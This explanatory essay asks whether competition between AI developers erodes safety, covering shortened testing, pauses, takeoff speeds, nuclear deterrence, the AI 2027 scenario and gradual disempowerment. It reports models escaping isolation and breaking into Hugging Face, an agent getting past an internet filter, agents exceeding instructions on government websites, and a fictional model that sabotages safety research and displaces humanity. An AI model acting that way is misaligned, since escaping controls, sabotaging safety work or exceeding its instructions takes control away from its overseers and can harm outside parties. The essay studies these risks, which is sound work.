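OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, it ran the main safety tests of GPT-4o in roughly a week, according to The Washington Post. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish. OpenAI presented the model on May 13, the day before the conference began. The company said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

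This is probably the clearest public case in which a specific rival's plans shortened a model's testing. But the account relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that the hurry caused serious harm.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, when it had previously given them months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

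A few days later OpenAI gave a different explanation for its faster testing. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence". It added that experts would still examine models in depth.

Both explanations could be true. A company that tests one new model a year for 180 days does as much testing as one that tests 12 updates for 15 days each. An update may also need less scrutiny because it resembles a model the company already knows. But 12 short tests would all miss a problem that takes two months to find. And competition may be the reason for the faster schedule that OpenAI wanted its tests to match.

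Anthropic has relaxed its testing schedule too. In October 2024 it extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic did not mention rivals. The same update replaced a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities with a more general requirement.

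### Early releases, resources and secrecy

Competition has clearly affected when companies release models. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI products, according to a presentation seen by The New York Times. Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues that it would be a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later". These are among the best examples of competition as a cause because both companies were responding to a sudden change in the market. However, the risks they were accepting were mostly false or offensive answers and damage to their reputations, rather than catastrophe.

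Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. ChatGPT then came to dominate the market. Other developers could have concluded that delaying a release for safety reasons means losing customers to competitors.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Competition may have influenced the priorities Leike criticized, but so may a wish for growth or the conflict among OpenAI's leaders after its board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

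By August 2026, however, OpenAI had shifted some resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its new monitoring of models added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Its willingness to use so much scarce capacity for monitoring suggests that it did not care only about growth.

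Companies openly say that competition is one reason they withhold information. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or methods, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety, though it did publish a long account of the model's risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its first safety information about three weeks later. Until then, the public was using a model whose tests outsiders could not examine, but there is no direct evidence that a rival's schedule caused the gap.

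OpenAI recently decided to disclose more about its pace of progress by publishing how well successive models predict text, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### Did competition contribute to the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the Hugging Face platform, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI gives this account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

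OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools such as a web browser.

Competition could have contributed. The monitoring OpenAI has since added is expensive, and a company facing close competition has a reason to put off that expense until it seems necessary. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rivalry was already leading AI companies to cut corners, and that the consequences would grow as models became more capable. The break-in happened ten months later and is consistent with his warning.

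But a company with no rivals might also have failed to buy costly protection against something its models had never done. And OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure a danger, not to save time. As with the Windscale fire, it is easy to document the pressure but hard to connect it to the accident. To show that competition was a cause, investigators would need evidence that someone at OpenAI proposed better monitoring or containment and that managers refused because it would slow the company down.

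### When OpenAI slowed down

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that threshold, so a written policy seems to have influenced a costly decision. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework.

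The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement.

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filter that kept it off the internet, and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). The wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites during the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause ended on October 1, and the company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

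During this pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistent agents, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

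In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they would need to know OpenAI's original release plan for each model. The company also said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*).

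These decisions refute the claim that competition always overrides safety. They are weaker evidence against the claim that competition makes companies less careful, because OpenAI acted only after its agents had escaped their limits. Lawmakers and researchers were also putting pressure on the company, and another break-in could have harmed it more than a short delay. Each pause lasted about two weeks or less, which is too short to show what OpenAI would do if safety required it to fall six months behind.

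Pressure from investors discourages AI companies from slowing down. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which suggests that investor pressure has limits.

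Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition can also improve safety if customers avoid models that behave badly. But it protects much less against dangers to people who are not customers, or dangers that appear while a company is using a model internally.

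### What the companies' own staff fear

The Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) found that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

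Employees' fears deserve weight because employees know things that outsiders do not, and many own shares that would lose value if development stopped. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning, according to Martin. OpenAI employees resigned around the same time.

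But these are mostly fears about how dangerous the models are. Someone could hold them while believing the company was being as careful as it could. If the companies are withholding their strongest models from the public, that is evidence against the idea that competition forces early releases.

A company can keep a model from customers and still use it to write code and do research, which helps it stay ahead. Employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Release dates are therefore becoming a worse measure of how much risk a company is taking.

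### What data would settle the question

The most useful record would be a dated log for each model, showing when internal use began, how many hours experts spent testing it, which tests they dropped, and its planned and actual release dates. Researchers could then compare similar models from the same company. If testing was shorter when a rival was about to launch, competition was probably a cause. If testing shortened at the same rate regardless of what rivals were doing, automation would be a better explanation.

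Figures for spending on safety need similar care. If a company doubles the computing power it uses for safety while its total computing power grows fourfold, executives can truthfully say that the amount used for safety has doubled, and critics can truthfully say that safety's share has halved. Which figure matters depends on whether the work needed to make a model safe grows with the model.

Internal messages and board minutes would show companies' motives better than statistics, particularly where managers rejected precautions that staff had proposed. The records for GPT-6.2 Astra would be especially useful because OpenAI prepared that model just after it had lost time to its rivals and tightened its rules. The time it spent on testing would show whether catching up or following the tighter rules mattered more to the company.

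## Would a small lead grow into a decisive one?

If AI took over AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge lead in capability. That lead would be decisive only if the leader kept its models and methods from rivals and turned them into power before the rivals caught up. Nuclear weapons make that last step doubtful, because a country that has them can refuse to give in even to a much stronger opponent.

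### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that one project is more likely to end up in control if the takeoff, his term for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Rivals in past technology races were often a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite about four months before the first American one, and tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the first American test. If AI projects are similarly spaced and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have superintelligence before anyone else's takeoff has begun. In a slow takeoff, many projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

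Bostrom expected the gap between the leading project and its rival to widen during the takeoff, because AI would do more and more of the leader's research while the rival still relied on people. The leader could then use its superintelligence to invent weapons, break into other countries' computers and stop rival projects.

A lead of a few months would become decisive only if AI research sped up sharply, the leader kept its advantages, and better AI quickly turned into superior force.

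### How three months can become two and a half years

Suppose developers A and B each gain one unit of capability a month, and B is three months behind. Once a developer's system reaches 100 units, it can do AI research by itself, and that developer's progress becomes ten times faster.

| Months after A reaches 100 | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| **1** | 110 | 98 | 12 |
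| **2** | 120 | 99 | 21 |
| **3** | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| **6** | 160 | 130 | 30 |

When B reaches 100, the gap has grown from 3 units to 30, an amount of progress that used to take two and a half years. But B is still only three months behind, the time it will take to reach A's present level. A therefore has a large advantage but must use it quickly, whether to overpower B or to spend part of the three months on safety.

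The result changes if the developers have different amounts of computing power, if A's work leaks, or if progress slows down again.

| Change to the example | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30 | 30 |
| **More chips let A advance by 20 units a month after reaching 100** | 60 | 90 |
| **More chips let B advance by 20 units a month after reaching 100** | 30 | 0 |
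| **After two months, B steals a model that A finished a month earlier** | 10 | 10 |
| **Progress falls back to one unit a month at 120** | 21 | 3 |

Once AI does the research, the number of chips available to run it may matter more than which developer reached that point first. No AI company controls most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power had grown to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that frontier developers used a minority of it. A developer that was behind but had enough money could therefore buy or rent much more computing power, unless export controls prevented it.

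Theft shortens the delay between A and B, and after the speed-up each month cut from the delay reduces the gap by 10 units. B can also shorten the delay by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. If A sold access to a 110-unit model after one month, and copying its answers brought B up to 100, B would begin its own fast progress two months early and the gap would settle at 10. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. A could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but would lose the income from customers.

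If A sells a system that can do AI research, B can use it and might not need to copy the model. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic's public models might speed up outside engineers more than OpenAI's internal models speed up OpenAI's own, and that many people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models.

Methods spread too. DeepSeek released a model of the same type as OpenAI's o1 within four months. Better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, which is less than outsiders had tended to estimate. Algorithms spread more easily than computing power because employees can take them along when they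 change jobs. However, Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A leader with more chips can therefore develop new methods to replace those that leak.

Falling costs help followers match what the leader could do earlier, but don't necessarily help them catch up. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer six months behind pays a little over a quarter of what the leader paid for the same score. By then the leader has advanced further, and it can use the same savings to run more copies of its own AI.

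### How far apart are the developers now?

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a rough idea of how far Chinese models trail American ones in hacking, an important skill. In October 2026, the strongest open-weight model on its hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In the example, if progress became ten times faster, a six-month delay would produce a gap of 60 units, twice the gap from a three-month delay.

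This measurement compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves, so it only roughly compares China with the United States. A Chinese developer may have a better model that it has not released, and the results for hacking may not hold for other skills.

The gap among the American leaders is harder to express in months because the order changes so often. *My picture of the present in AI* says Google DeepMind's models are substantially worse at coding and AI research, but that is one observer's opinion. Public rankings also leave out models that companies use only internally. If one company releases each model as soon as it is ready and another waits three months, the two could look level when the second is three months ahead.

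Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate of the company's pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A foreign government that sees only the released models could misjudge both the size of a lead and how fast it is growing.

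### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now does a large part of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Individual results differ widely from the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

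Agents that complete nearly half of such tasks are still far from doing half of all research, and people still have to catch their failures. If a project needed ten of these tasks in a row, and each had an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish the project unaided about once in 2,400 attempts.

People also choose most of the problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. But it describes the most senior work as deciding which problems are worth solving, and says that current AI still falls short of a system that could design its own successor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that frontier agents perform poorly on open-ended research questions, though it doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would require AI to handle such questions.

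The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (1.9 times as fast on the main index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

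Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. The redactions also show that Anthropic thinks it has a lead in methods and could lose it by disclosing them.

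Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve enough to make up the difference. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study.

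Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power grows about 3.75-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply the gain by another 3, for a total of about 11-fold. Doubling the overall pace would raise the yearly gain to about 127-fold. If computing power still grew only 3.75-fold, algorithms would have to improve 34-fold in a year, which would take 3.2 years at their original rate. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

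Better algorithms depend on both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of improvement. Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises this to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

By the same arithmetic, a tenfold acceleration would require algorithms to improve about 21 times as fast and researchers to work more than 400 times as fast, even if ideas did not get harder to find. That may be possible for AI, which can run in many copies without rest. But the doubling that METR measured would only widen a gap of 3 units to 6.

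Cotra and Mowshowitz stress that the speed-up could compound. Simply extending the trend would put full automation of AI research less than a year away, and METR found no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### Would an intelligence explosion keep going?

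Economists often model an intelligence explosion with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is a measure of AI capability and k sets the starting speed. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is above 1, each gain speeds up the next so much that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Nobody expects capability to become infinite, but the equation might describe a period of extremely fast growth.

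Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such models leave out an important factor, the time each round of AI producing better AI takes, which Ord calls the generation time. However clever an improved model's design, a developer cannot benefit from it until it has been trained.

In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, computers take two years to double in speed, and then AI researchers running on them take over the work of speeding them up. The next doubling takes one year because the researchers are twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and speed becomes infinite four years after the start. This result requires the doubling time to shrink to zero. If no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. Speed then grows at a constant rate of 16-fold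 a year.

How much a lead matters in a race depends on how long it is compared with the time capability takes to double. If capability doubles every three months, a rival three months behind has half the leader's capability. If it doubles every week, the same rival has about one eight-thousandth of the leader's capability. A leader that shortens its development cycle can therefore gain more than one that only started earlier.

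Ord thinks generation times could fall a lot but would probably reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the process. A better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over from people, continue for a while at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and then level off. Progress might stop far below perfect intelligence, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips or a shortage of training data.

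If everyone faces the same ceiling, the leader's advantage would be large but temporary, because the others catch up once the leader reaches it, as in the example where progress slows at 120 units. A limit on computing power could have a similar effect. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share of the world's chips rapidly for a few years, after which further growth would require the economy to change.

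Others doubt the process would get so far. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys the critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that the case for an explosion relies on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu examined whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back. They got opposite answers depending on whether they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

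METR's measurement cannot settle this, because growth over a limited period does not show whether the process will later explode or stall. The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. Chess programs improve steadily on Elo, the usual rating scale for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord warns that AI progress could become dangerously fast even without an explosion. A constant tenfold speed-up, as in the example of A and B, would fit a decade of progress into each year and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

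### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country with far better AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways AI might overcome those weapons. It might find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers meant to survive a first strike, or control a missile defence that lets nothing through.

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that neither would work reliably. Both tasks are extremely complex, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. The defender could deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely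 invade a nuclear-armed rival.

An attacker trying to destroy all of a defender's weapons must be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose the defender has 200 weapons that could survive an ordinary attack, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. A missile defence faces the same problem if a single warhead can destroy a city.

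Failures are not really independent, which can favour either side. An unexpected decoy might save half the defender's weapons at once, or an attacker might disable all of them by breaking into the system that relays launch orders. Breaking into that system is more promising for a superintelligence than hunting submarines one by one, which is why disconnecting such systems from outside networks matters so much.

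Fearon's argument can account only for the countermeasures and methods of attack that people already know, and a superintelligence might discover new ones. Still, the attacking government would have to risk its own cities on a plan it had never tried and perhaps could not understand. It would also have to trust the AI that proposed the plan, which could be unwise if the system was misaligned. The defender would have its own advanced AI, perhaps only a few months behind the attacker's.

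Even if deterrence held, the leader could become far richer than everyone else and dominate countries that have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence also offers little protection against subversion. Fearon expects AGI to make it easier to turn a society against itself, and to help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and considers these dangers greater than the risk of one great power conquering another. But a leading state could also use subversion, which might weaken a rival's government without giving it an obvious reason to launch its missiles.

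### The time it takes to build things

Designing a weapon takes less time than equipping an army with it. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Much of that delay came from design problems and bureaucracy, which AI might reduce. But a country whose lead lasts three months gains no advantage from a new aircraft if its factory needs a year to produce enough of them.

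AI could also speed up the factories, for example by designing better machines and running robots. But existing factories would have to build the first of these machines, from materials that existing mines and suppliers can deliver. In the example, A does thirty months of research in three months, but if its supply of steel and chips still grows at the old rate, it gets only three months' worth of new supplies in that time.

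Cyberattacks are a more likely route to sudden power because software does not have to be manufactured. An AI system that finds an unknown weakness could exploit it in thousands of places within hours. The advantage might not last, since a rival could use slightly older AI to find and repair many of the same weaknesses. A rival that believed its deterrent was about to fail might also act before the leader was ready.

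The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest historical test of whether a technical lead brings control. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another world war. Bostrom considered this precedent and thought a superintelligence might make taking control easier and less risky than a nuclear war would have been. But the United States had four years to use its advantage, while a developer whose rivals were six months behind would have to invent, build and use something more effective than the bomb in an eighth of that time.

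## What happens if several developers reach human level together?

Each developer would have to decide how much to reveal, how much authority to give its AI, and whether to make deals with its rivals or steal from them. Competition would push all of them to give their AI more authority than they would like, and people could lose control even if no single system seized it. Several AI systems might still be safer than one, but only if the good ones could restrain the bad ones and they did not all fail in the same way.

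### Releasing, stealing and delegating

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of these choices, is fictional. It describes, month by month, a race between an invented American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors.

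The first choice is whether to release the best system or hide it. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. The company keeps it private, partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself and partly because it wants to use the model for research. Few outsiders who might spot a problem know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment.

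OpenBrain changes course in July, when other American companies release systems nearly as good as the one it had in January. It releases a cheap version of its newest model, which easily outperforms theirs. Hiding a system makes less sense once a rival is about to sell something similar, so close rivals probably release more than a leader with a long head start would. The companies that have fallen behind also lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president is on OpenBrain's side.

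China has to decide when to steal a model from OpenBrain. Its spies believe they can steal a whole model perhaps once before OpenBrain tightens its security. Taking the current model would mean giving up the chance to steal a better one, but they might lose access if they wait. They steal Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain keeps an advantage after the theft because it has 20% of the world's AI computing power, while China's DeepCent has 10%. In August, DeepCent is still working at half OpenBrain's pace.

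In the story, alliances form mostly within each country. China merges its AI research around DeepCent. The White House draws up a plan to take data centres from the weaker American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of computing power to 50%. China, which expects to lose, is interested in an arms control treaty, but American diplomats do not take up its overtures. Two sides that were level would have more reason to talk, since neither could count on winning.

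The hardest choice to reverse is how much work to delegate to AI. By April 2027, OpenBrain's model does in a day what people need several days to check. If checking takes four days, the company can either check everything and run at a quarter of its possible speed, or run at full speed and check only a quarter of the work. Once the model doubles its pace, running at full speed means checking only an eighth. OpenBrain uses older AI models to do most of the checking, so its safety comes to depend on them.

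By September a newer model, Agent-4, runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and has significant control over its daily operations. Agent-4 is misaligned, and the older models find signs that it is sabotaging research on AI safety. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to its predecessor. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra training and monitoring.

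The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, and its next model advises top officials, arranges a fake peace treaty with its Chinese counterpart and eventually displaces humanity, according to Buteau's *AI 2027 is a scenario not a prediction*. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people survive, but Rodriguez and Cox describe the result as an irreversible concentration of power.

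### Where events have departed from the scenario

AI 2027 is a story and not evidence that events will go as it describes, but it contains enough dated predictions to check. AI progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted and is now ahead of it on one important measure. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. That April, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track.

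METR's study of Anthropic then led the forecasters to shorten their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the study that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as before, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Much of this change rests on METR's single, uncertain estimate for one company.

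The race is also closer than AI 2027 predicted. AI Futures Project put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. This makes OpenBrain's dilemma worse, because a company that paused for two months could lose its lead to an American competitor, even without competition from China. It also makes the White House's plan in the scenario less practical, since officials would first have to agree on which company was the leader.

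China's AI companies still compete with one another, and several have given away the weights of leading models. In the story, by contrast, China begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and moves its best researchers into one guarded zone. The real US and Chinese governments also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which their fictional counterparts had not done by August 2027.

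OpenAI also acted differently from OpenBrain, the company in the scenario. In the scenario, the public learns about the dangerous model from a leaked memo, while executives argue against stopping. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins itself and twice paused its most advanced training, though OpenBrain's safety team was asking for a much greater sacrifice than those short pauses.

### How control could slip away without a takeover

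In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from a system that schemes against its developer. Several writers have described a danger that develops more slowly and involves no scheming.

Nick Bostrom discussed this scenario in the chapters on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence*, where he compared workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because cars and tractors did their work more cheaply. If AI could do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, people without savings or public support could not live on their wages. Developers can also copy an AI worker in minutes, so the number of AI workers could grow until each one earned barely enough to pay for its own computing power. At the extreme, Bostrom imagined an economy that keeps producing advanced technology when no one is left who could enjoy it.

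The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrated the idea with stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one of them, companies appoint AI chief executives, which at first meet their human boards regularly to check that they are doing what the boards want. Because the meetings slow the companies down, one board after another tells its AI to carry on without meeting, although every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines do not.

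Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process, such as a war or an economy, that continues no matter which people or machines carry out its parts. A company that dismissed its AI chief executive would not stop such a process, because competitors would take its customers.

A modest advantage is enough to drive this process if it lasts. Suppose an industry is split equally between firms that hand their decisions to AI and firms that keep people in charge, and the first group grows 10% faster each quarter. After five years, the first group is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times as large as the second. The firms that keep people in charge then have about 13% of the market, and after ten years they have about 2%.

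The result is very different if the advantage is small or temporary. If handing over decisions makes a firm 50% larger and growth is equal from then on, the cautious firms permanently keep 40% of the market. If the automated firms grow only 0.1% faster each quarter, the cautious ones still have 49.5% after five years. Researchers who debated the stories with Critch thought human control might put a firm at only about that small a disadvantage. They argued that an AI that obeyed its owners could run the business as fast as any competitor, leaving the owners to decide only what to do with the profits. Critch replied that the disadvantage could be large in the early years, when firms that pursue only growth can quickly push out the rest.

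In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to governments and culture. They think these institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, because companies cannot produce anything without workers and governments rely largely on the taxes those workers pay. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century.

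If AI does the work, institutions stop needing people, which also weakens people's deliberate control over those institutions. Strikes achieve nothing against a company without workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop them.

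People might not notice that they are losing control of the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 60% to 12%. Their income doubles, but the share of the economy they control falls by 80%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

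Competition between developers or states removes the option of stopping the handover of control to AI. A government without rivals could slow the handover whenever it seemed to be going wrong, but one with rivals has to worry that an army or ministry run by people will be too slow against one run by AI. Making each AI obey its owner would not solve this, because the owners themselves would be giving the orders to speed up.

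There are good reasons to doubt that the process would run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for some essential work, those people would keep their bargaining power. Obedient AI systems might also help their owners negotiate an agreement to stop, since by assumption nearly all the owners dislike where they are heading. Kulveit and colleagues, however, say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

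### Are several AI systems safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be better off if many superintelligent systems survived than if one defeated all the others. They imagine that each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats the rest, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and people could join a coalition with those systems, as small countries do in world politics.

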